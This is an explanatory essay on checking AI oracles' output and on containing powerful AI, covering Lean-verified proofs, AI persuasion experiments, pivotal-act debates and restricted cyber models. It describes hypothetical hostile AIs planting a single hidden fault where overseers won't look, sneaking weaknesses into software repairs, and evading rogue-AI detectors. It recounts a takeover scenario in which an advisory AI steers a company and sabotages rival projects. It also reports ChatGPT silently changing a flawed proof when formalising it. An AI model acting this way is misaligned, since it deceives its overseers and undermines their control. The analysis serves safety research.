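OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them and revised fourteen more. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), and Lean would have rejected an argument broken by a sign error.

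Readers have much less to check when a result has a Lean proof. In August OpenAI released ten results, all with Lean proofs, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) put at 249 pages. Readers who trust Lean can skip the arguments and check only that the formal statements match the theorems OpenAI claims. Without Lean, they need experts, and OpenAI's own *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review.

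Experts are struggling to check the October results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reported. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, which are more than half. Other papers are so badly written that specialists can't follow them. A mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and would have put it "straight into the bin" had he received it as a journal editor. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about the release, and its reply described at least one of the best-known results as a serious hallucination. This is little evidence of an error, since a weaker model may be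 no better than a person at judging a stronger model's proof.

Even a Lean proof guarantees less than it seems to. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factored version equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

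They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's best-known proof, announced in September, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check is no evidence that the paper is right, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

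Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This would rule out a method guaranteed to work on every text, but it wouldn't stop people from checking a particular translation.

The danger for an oracle's owner is that the computer checks only the formal theorem, while people read and act on the explanation beside it. An engineer who built something that depended on the four-derivative bound would be relying on a claim nobody had verified.

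Overall, the release is good evidence against the general step in point 30. People now have strong grounds to believe hundreds of results that they had failed to find, and they didn't have to trust the model. But mathematics has better checking tools than any other field, and even there checking has fallen far behind. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and it is withholding all 1,147 pages until a committee of five physicists is convinced that the proof is correct.

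### Fifty hidden faults

When people have to check an answer themselves, they are more likely to miss a fault in a longer one. Suppose a plan contains 50 hidden faults and a checker catches each one independently with probability 0.95. The checker has only a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of catching them all, and misses 2.5 on average.

The calculation assumes that the catches are independent, so missing one fault doesn't change the checker's chance of missing the next. Real mistakes tend to cluster. At the extreme, a checker might understand the whole plan 95% of the time and none of it otherwise. Then the chance that anything gets through is only 5%, but when it happens, all 50 faults get through. A second checker with the same skill and unrelated blind spots would cut the 92% to about 12%. Two people with the same training, or two copies of the same AI, would probably share blind spots,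 so the gain would be smaller.

These figures are realistic for accidental faults. A hostile AI would do better to plant a single fault where its overseers were least likely to look, because if it planted 50, the checker would almost certainly catch at least one and a cautious developer would then throw out the whole plan. The developer would need to know the chance of catching that single fault, and it can't learn this by testing its checkers on faults that people invented.

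### Biology and strategy

Biological designs often can't be checked quickly. An oracle might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it on volunteers, and a side effect might not appear for five years. A developer with a six-month lead would have to use the vaccine largely on trust. Bench tests of a new material or engine might take only a few weeks.

Strategy is even harder to check. A plan to make a rival surrender depends on how the rival's leaders will react, and they will react only once. Planners can rehearse it in a war game, but the people playing the rival will act on their own ideas of how its leaders think. If the oracle understands those leaders better than the players do, the war game may reject a good plan or approve a bad one. Yudkowsky's point 30 is strongest here, because the people checking the plan don't know what makes it work.

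A developer can partly get around this by carrying out a plan in stages and stopping if an early stage goes differently from the oracle's prediction. That suits a trade embargo, which a government can lift, but not a first strike on a rival's missiles, which can't be undone.

### Persuasion

Persuasive writing is a special problem because it influences the people who are supposed to check it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, to measure how persuasive recent AI models are. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI, and the median chat lasted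 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in agreement with the change after a chat about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which the AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
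| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made its messages shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When they limited it to about 50 words and made it wait around 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very bad at telling accurate claims from false ones. The correlation between the share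 of claims that were false and the feeling that the other party had made things up was 0.05.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy chats. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

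It's unclear how much of this carries over to a minister with an oracle. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions with nothing at stake, whereas a minister has staff, time and other advisers. But a minister might also consult the oracle every day for years, and it would be far more capable than the models in the study. Even if the persuasion fades, the minister could make an irreversible decision before it does.

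The finding about slow, short messages is more encouraging. It fits Bostrom's idea of asking an oracle for a flaw in a proposed AI design in no more than twenty words. Short answers give the AI less room for manipulation, but they also exclude most of what makes a superintelligent adviser useful.

### The adviser whose advice everyone follows

An adviser that is nearly always right may end up in charge even if it isn't persuasive. Sotala imagines a company whose AI officially only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

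Each employee has good reason to follow the AI. Suppose the AI gets one yes-or-no question in a hundred wrong and a manager gets one in ten wrong, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right eleven times out of twelve. A manager who overrules it will usually be wrong and will have to explain the decision. Sotala cites a remark by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that modern bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and he thinks that following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better. After a few years, the company may have nobody left who is used to making the decisions.

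The eleven-out-of-twelve figure depends on the AI's mistakes being unintentional. An AI trying to mislead the company could give good advice for years and bad advice once. Its record would come mostly from questions whose answers the company could check, such as whether a product sold. Bostrom's sampling method has the same weakness, and here nobody chose which questions were in the sample.

In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google lets a strategy AI guide its product launches. Google grows richer and more influential, and the AI nudges it towards more questionable actions until society can no longer stop the company. The AI also writes hard-to-understand code that detects and subtly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Google becomes the dominant power in the world. It gets this decisive advantage with an AI that officially only advises, but by then the AI is in control.

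Google's staff lose their last real chance to stop this when they run code they don't understand. A stricter company would run only code that came with a proof that it met a specification, and would treat everything else as a suggestion for people to investigate. It would still get a lot from its AI: better algorithms, software that is hard to hack, perhaps a rival's decrypted messages, and designs that engineers could test. A great power that added these to its army and industry might well overwhelm a much weaker state. It probably couldn't disarm another nuclear power with them, because that would also take a strategy that had to work the first time.

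The strict rule also slows the developer down. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, and mathematicians were still trying to follow it when they met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, seven weeks later, according to Hindustan Times. They already had a Lean proof as assurance that the effort was worthwhile. A developer with a six-month lead that insisted on understanding every answer before acting on it could get through three answers of that difficulty in sequence, or more if it had enough experts to work on several at once.

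## An AI built for one large task

If an oracle's owner acts only on answers it can check, a rival could still finish its own AI. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI spent years on a proposal meant to solve this problem. A developer would build an AI for one very large task, use it once to stop every other project from building a dangerous AI, and then take as long as necessary to learn how to build anything more ambitious.

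### Orders that come to an end

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that MIRI was becoming more interested in sponsoring technical work on AIs that carry out short-term goals for their users. His example was an AI whose user wants all cars painted pink. A safe AI would paint the cars and stop, rather than go on to fill the universe with pink cars.

Arbital uses the name task-directed AGI for what Bostrom calls a genie. It takes orders that can be completed, such as "cure this patient", rather than open-ended ones such as "cure as many people as possible". An AI with bounded orders can stay weaker than a sovereign, which would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its makers would also have to describe only a safe way of doing the task, for example curing cancer in a way that the patients survive, rather than everything that people value. Arbital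 estimates that this might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

The drawback of a genie's obedience is that its operators face temptation every time they give an order, whereas the builders of a sovereign face it mainly while building it. Nothing in the genie's design makes the operators stop after one use.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers used to call catastrophes pivotal too, but since late 2021 they have reserved the word for events that secure a win or make one much more likely. Stopping every rival project is the kind of pivotal act that matters most in a race.

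The definition is deliberately strict because people are tempted to argue that whatever they're working on helps a little. Curing cancer doesn't count, nor does proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market. Arbital describes an oracle that outputs formal proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This AI would be very safe, but nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world if proved. OpenAI's mathematics release gave people proofs they could read, and it still did nothing to stop anyone from building an AI.

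Arbital's positive example is a genie that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to work out how to make AI safe, but they would no longer be racing people who work at the same speed. Arbital also lists making some humans much more intelligent than anyone alive, which might not need a superhuman AI.

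### Points 5 to 7: why the AI can't be weak

*AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published on its website, argues in point 5 that a developer can always build something as harmless as a sponge, but a sponge won't prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky expected five more groups to gain the capability to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining it. In a September 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, he estimated that the leaders would have between three months and two years to act.

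Point 6 is that the first developers therefore have to do something very large with their AI while there are still few of them. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", which are the chips companies use to train and run AI. In the version he described to Ngo, self-replicating nanomachines spread through the air, melt every GPU, and do nothing else.

He doesn't recommend this. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed, and he uses it as an example because he thinks every act that would work lies far outside what politicians are willing to discuss. If someone is horrified, he can answer that he doesn't plan to do it. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he didn't name it. The proposal is therefore hard to judge, because the GPU example gives an idea of how capable the AI must be, but the act he would choose might need fewer or different permissions.

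In point 7, he argues that no weak AI could do the job. If ordinary ability were enough to stop all the other projects, people could do it today. They can't, because the other projects don't want to stop and their staff are about as capable as anyone else. So the developer needs an AI that can do things people couldn't have worked out for themselves, and he thinks that much power is never safe merely because it is limited.

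AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. It found protein shapes that nobody had been able to work out, and it poses no threat of taking over, so an AI can exceed people in one field without being dangerous in general. But knowing protein shapes doesn't stop a rival laboratory, and Yudkowsky claims only that no single system is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop one. He doesn't prove this, but observes that nobody has named an exception.

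### Points 8 and 9: from permission to ability

Yudkowsky's argument in point 8 implies that an AI able to burn GPUs could also do other things on that scale. He says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the skills are the same. A developer can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but that is a limit on what it wants to do, which is much harder to check than a limit on what it can do.

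Arbital's *Limited AGI* makes the same point about design. A general AI doesn't have one hand-built module for cars and another for planes, so nobody can set its ability with each to a different level. More ability and resources also help with almost any task, so the developer would have to suppress the AI's reasons to acquire them in many places at once.

People still disagree about how far skills spread from one task to others. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) grants that they spread somewhat, but not enough to justify Yudkowsky's claim that they do so "readily". A commenter replied that AI companies now train their models on as many kinds of problem as they can so that skills generalise, and that the models will therefore pick up abilities that nobody trained. The commenter's side looks stronger in the GPU example, because an AI that can design machines to find and destroy chips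 in every country, while the chips' owners try to prevent it, already has most of the skills it would need to attack the owners.

In point 9, Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as people actively maintain the features that keep it from melting down. The AI would be able to kill everybody, and the developer would rely on having built it not to.

The four-step argument changes here, since in its original form a developer creates the danger by granting permissions. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems in *AGI Ruin* includes an AI that can build nanomachines and is authorised to do so. The next has the same ability but no authorisation, and it gets onto the internet and pays someone to put the ingredients together. He treats a first mistake with either as fatal. If he is right, withholding permission from an AI that capable gains very little,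 and tight control has to begin with what the developer chooses to build.

How much this matters depends on how far an AI could get by thinking alone. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix them in a beaker, and the mixture assembles itself into a tiny factory. That might work if the design is right the first time. If the design takes two hundred failed attempts in a well-equipped laboratory, the AI needs regular access to one, which the developer can refuse. Nobody has built such a factory, so nobody knows how many attempts it would take.

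### The permissions it would take to burn the GPUs

Even an AI that could act without permission would need some if it were to do the job openly for its developer.

An AI built to disable the world's GPUs would need to be widely deployed in some form, because GPUs are spread across data centres, offices and bedrooms everywhere. The AI could perhaps stay in one building and send out machines that worked without it. But those machines would need a good deal of intelligence of their own to enter unfamiliar buildings, tell a GPU from the electronics in a heart monitor and get past people guarding the GPUs.

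An AI built to destroy AI chips would have to act without approval for each one. If there were ten million chips and each approval took a minute, a thousand reviewers working eight hours a day would finish in about three weeks, but the owners would notice on the first day and start hiding their chips or shooting back. The developer would therefore have to approve the whole plan once and let it run. The reviewers would also know only what the machines reported to them.

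The machines in Yudkowsky's example copy themselves. The developer could provide a small first batch, and their number would then grow without further funding, so nobody could stop the growth by cutting a budget.

Finally, people would have to rely on a design they couldn't fully check. They could release the machines in a sealed chamber full of GPUs and see whether the machines melted the GPUs and then stopped, but they couldn't test how the machines behave in ten million different places. Yudkowsky notes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at melting all the GPUs, because people would notice.

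The developer could withdraw approval most easily after the task was done. If the AI had stayed in its building, people could switch it off. But they couldn't recall machines scattered across the world. They would have to trust that the machines would stop copying themselves as designed, just as they had trusted the rest of the design.

Any chip factories that survived could start replacing the lost GPUs within months. The developer would then have to repeat the act, destroy the factories too, or leave the machines in place to melt the new GPUs. According to Arbital, in the good case an AI would prevent hostile superintelligences only temporarily. A temporary ban is easier to accept, but the developer would have to use the time well or give the order again.

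### Ngo: could the AI understand more and want less?

Ngo suggested a gentler task, making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, because it requires the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which an AI that engineers nanomachines can avoid. He expected any solution that worked in practice to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about subjects it didn't need.

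Ngo replied that an AI might understand the world much better than people do and still have little drive to change it. He argued that humans evolved by running around trying to survive, and that they seek power largely because their ancestors gained from taking over the tribe. An AI that had only learned to answer questions would have a different history. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the fact that AIs had solved several famous challenges, including chess, while being much less general than people had expected.

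Yudkowsky agreed with a fair amount of this. He thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem-prover that had no goals in the world, and if a machine-readable proof could save the world he would drop everything else to work on one. But he objected that science takes more than proving theorems. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and he thought planning how to bring about a particular result was the skill that makes an AI dangerous.

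Ngo thought an AI could have a little of this skill without having a lot. It might plan experiments lasting hours or days but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky said he would limit an AI's memory as one precaution, but he didn't expect such limits to hold reliably. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and still worked on passages of about 4,000.

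Each time, he came back to what anyone would do with the weakened AI. Ngo expected people to use it first to create wealth and make scientific discoveries, in a world that took advanced AI much more seriously, but he admitted that his ideas about pivotal acts weren't very specific. Ngo may well be right that an AI can have understanding without ambition. No leading AI company has seriously tested this, because they're all trying to sell a model that can do many kinds of work for a long time without help.

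### Christiano: many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano thinks the search for a pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he lists several things a well-behaved AI could do that would each lower the danger, none of which has to be decisive by itself. It could speed up alignment research and give convincing demonstrations of what a badly aligned AI would do. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively, such as easily hacked computers or neglected ways of making money.

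He also thinks Yudkowsky misjudges the order of events. He expects that by the time any AI can build nanomachines, somewhat weaker AIs will already have transformed research or caused disasters in more ordinary ways, so developers will have had years to learn from failures that didn't kill anybody. He accepts that they must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks they can learn something useful beforehand.

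Yudkowsky's essay suggests a reply. Small contributions help everyone a little, but they don't stop a careless laboratory from carrying on, and one such laboratory is enough. This reply is good if attackers have such a large advantage that a single hostile AI can beat a world full of friendly ones, but poor if defenders can keep up. Neither side can show whether attackers will have that advantage.

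The two plans also require giving AIs different permissions. Christiano's plan requires deploying AIs widely for a long time, but these would be weaker AIs whose mistakes people can correct. Yudkowsky's plan may require the AI for only a few weeks, but people would have to trust it enormously during that time. Relying on AIs for economic work also creates problems for Christiano's plan, since an AI that does most of the work is hard to switch off.

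Christiano also objects that a laboratory able to destroy the world's GPUs by force would have a decisive strategic advantage, and could use the same force to dictate anything else it liked. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, whatever it said about its limited aims. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be to prepare a takeover in secret.

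Yet he agrees with Yudkowsky about what powerful AIs could do. He thinks that if very powerful AIs with the wrong goals were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of their future. He also guesses that a world where AI only does research is less than a year away from one where it controls robots everywhere. So his view gives a developer little reason to think that keeping a powerful AI in a laboratory would be safe. He hopes people will have made it trustworthy by then.

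### Critch: the trouble with planning it

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a plan to shut down everyone else's AI projects by force would do harm long before anybody carried it out. He reasons that an organisation with such a plan would have to hire people willing to hack competitors or wreck their hardware, and its managers would have to wonder whether one of these employees might someday do the same to the organisation itself. Other laboratories would hear about the plan from departing staff, and fear for their property and perhaps their safety would make them race harder and take more risks.

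Critch accepts the first two steps of the case for a pivotal act: AGI could cause human extinction, and if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. He denies that the first safe project must therefore attack the others. He argues that well before a company has AGI, it will have surprising new capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI companies to build them.

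A commenter answered that people who favour a pivotal act are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions, and that saying this is the UN's job achieves nothing if the UN doesn't care. Both positions are reasonable, and they depend on a forecast about governments that neither technical argument can settle.

Two months later, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed that many states and companies could bring about the same result in pieces, by making the internet much more secure and installing a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment apparently running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a vague proposal only sounds gentler.

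Others in the discussion found a more practical weakness. A system that recognises rogue AIs must take in a lot of information and accept software updates, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it. A hostile AI could then silence the alarm while it moved to computers the emitters couldn't reach. False alarms would be dangerous too, especially if an American system identified a building in China as a target.

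Spreading the work among many governments would still prevent any single developer from holding the power to stop everyone, so none would face the temptation that comes with owning a genie. A related objection, in a comment under *Pivotal acts means something specific*, is that the term "pivotal act" pushes people towards heroic deeds when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

### MIRI's turn to a treaty

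MIRI no longer puts its hopes in this plan. In January 2024 it announced that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that its priority was now to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

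The treaty would do much of what burning the GPUs was supposed to do, but through inspectors and police, so no AI would need any permission. Point 7 doesn't rule it out either, because Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can stop the other projects today was about a small group facing competitors of roughly equal strength. Two governments that together control most of the world's advanced computing are in a different position, if they agree. The draft concedes that the political will doesn't exist yet.

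MIRI still allows for limited AI, but of a much more modest kind. The draft would let people keep using today's safe applications. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky said he might exempt AIs that were trained only on biology, not on internet text, and couldn't talk or plan, but he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated a shutdown. Such tools might help make people more intelligent, which is one item on Arbital's old list, but they wouldn't give their owner a decisive advantage.

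Some people sympathetic to MIRI's worries think it gave up on the technical side too early. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter argued that governments are more likely to sign a treaty if technical experts agree that an indefinite halt is better than doing their best with alignment. Most prominent experts already accept that the danger is real, he wrote, but MIRI still has to win the argument about what to do. He thought other researchers were arguing the details better than MIRI.

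## A cyber lead kept from general release: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built an AI so good at breaking into computers that the company offered some of its abilities only to chosen customers, for defence. Both companies had a real lead and used it while giving the AI fairly little freedom, though nobody has yet had to decide how to use a superintelligence.

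### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to release it generally. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but its programming skill makes it very good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding them. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system with a reputation for strong security.

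Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing. The first partners were eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected them to search their systems for flaws and to test their defences with simulated attacks. It offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

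In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people.

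Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million of credits for groups that help secure open-source software. In October the company set up three access levels that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), vetted security teams in the American public sector could use a later version, Mythos 5.2, on Amazon's government cloud by 1 December.

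Mythos Preview made nearly all of its discoveries of software flaws without human steering, so it acted without approval while it searched. But people decided what to do with its findings. They can use such findings even from an AI they don't trust, because a flaw is hard to find but fairly easy to confirm. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a sister body used AI models from several sources to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

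Confirming flaws still takes time. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk. These are the participants' own counts, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. If each flaw took an hour to verify, the work would have occupied about 190 people full-time for those four months. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used the model to review eight working systems in twelve days, which would previously have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic now regards verifying and repairing flaws as the slow part, and expects it to get slower as the models find more.

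Many partners also have the model write the repairs, which are harder to check than the flaws it finds. Someone can confirm a flaw by showing that it works once, but a repair has to work in every case without opening a new hole. If Mythos were to plant a weakness in the world's software, its repairs would be a better place for it than its lists of flaws. The rule that people approve each repair therefore matters a great deal, though it protects less if they are in a hurry.

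### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous abilities, gives two ways for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets them out:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target from beginning to end, when someone has given it only a broad goal.

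On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are good evidence for the first condition but weaker evidence for the second, which concerns whole operations rather than pieces of software and is closer to what a developer would need against a rival state.

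OpenAI released the model two days later. It went first to organisations in Daybreak, the company's programme for vetted defenders, and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version will review code for security flaws but won't create programs that exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

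The public seems to have the same model with stricter safeguards, so the restriction mostly limits what Astra will do rather than what it can do. Yudkowsky's complaint about the system that refuses to drive blue cars applies here. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other programs that monitor requests and accounts would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

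OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of extra access for approved customers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI has trained specially for security research. Customers must accept identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. In November OpenAI began offering selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it also rates as Critical. GPT-6 Cyber had already found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

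### How long the lead lasted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI has published its own figures for the same simulation.

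| Model | Who ran the test | Finished, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | AISI | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | AISI | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, May | AISI | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 |

By May, OpenAI had a model that did as well as Mythos Preview had done in April, so the lead lasted less than two months from Anthropic's announcement. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so the real lead was perhaps two or three months. The newer Mythos finished twice as often as GPT-5.5, but with only ten attempts, a gap of at least three successes would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two models were equally good. If the newer Mythos was in fact better, OpenAI didn't catch up until GPT-5.6 Sol, which was out by early August, making the lead about three months counting from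 May.

The lead was longer over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model AISI tested. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks.

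Adding 4 to 7 months to April gives a date between August and November 2026. AISI warned against using its figure this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually big jumps and open-weight models might take longer to match them. One later result suggests they are taking longer. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This doesn't settle the date, because the leading American models had improved since April. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would be between December 2026 and June 2027.

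Anthropic probably led OpenAI by one to three months, and led the models anyone can download by at least four months and possibly by more than a year. That left Anthropic almost no time to use its lead over OpenAI, but a government with both companies within its borders had the longer period. Astra's lead is harder to estimate because OpenAI compared it mainly with its own earlier models.

### What the holders gained

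The companies also benefited from the models' security work. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to examine the infrastructure where it trains its models, and tightened its defences based on the findings. A developer that wants to keep a lead has to stop others from stealing its models, so this may have been worth more to OpenAI than the fees.

The financial effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. Anthropic gave away a lot of usage at the start, and keeping a model from the general public means turning customers away. But demand was unusually strong. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

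Both companies also gained standing with governments. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA had received Mythos. OpenAI also supplies NATO, which has used as many as 300 billion tokens in a month. OpenAI has given its cyber models to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine uses them to protect civilian services.

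Anthropic gained some power over customers, because by choosing who got Mythos first it decided which companies could repair their systems early. It had much less power over its rivals. Google, which makes competing models, was one of the first partners, and OpenAI was soon able to offer something similar. The defensive work also gave away part of the advantage. When a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, the repair protects everyone who installs the update, including people in China and Russia.

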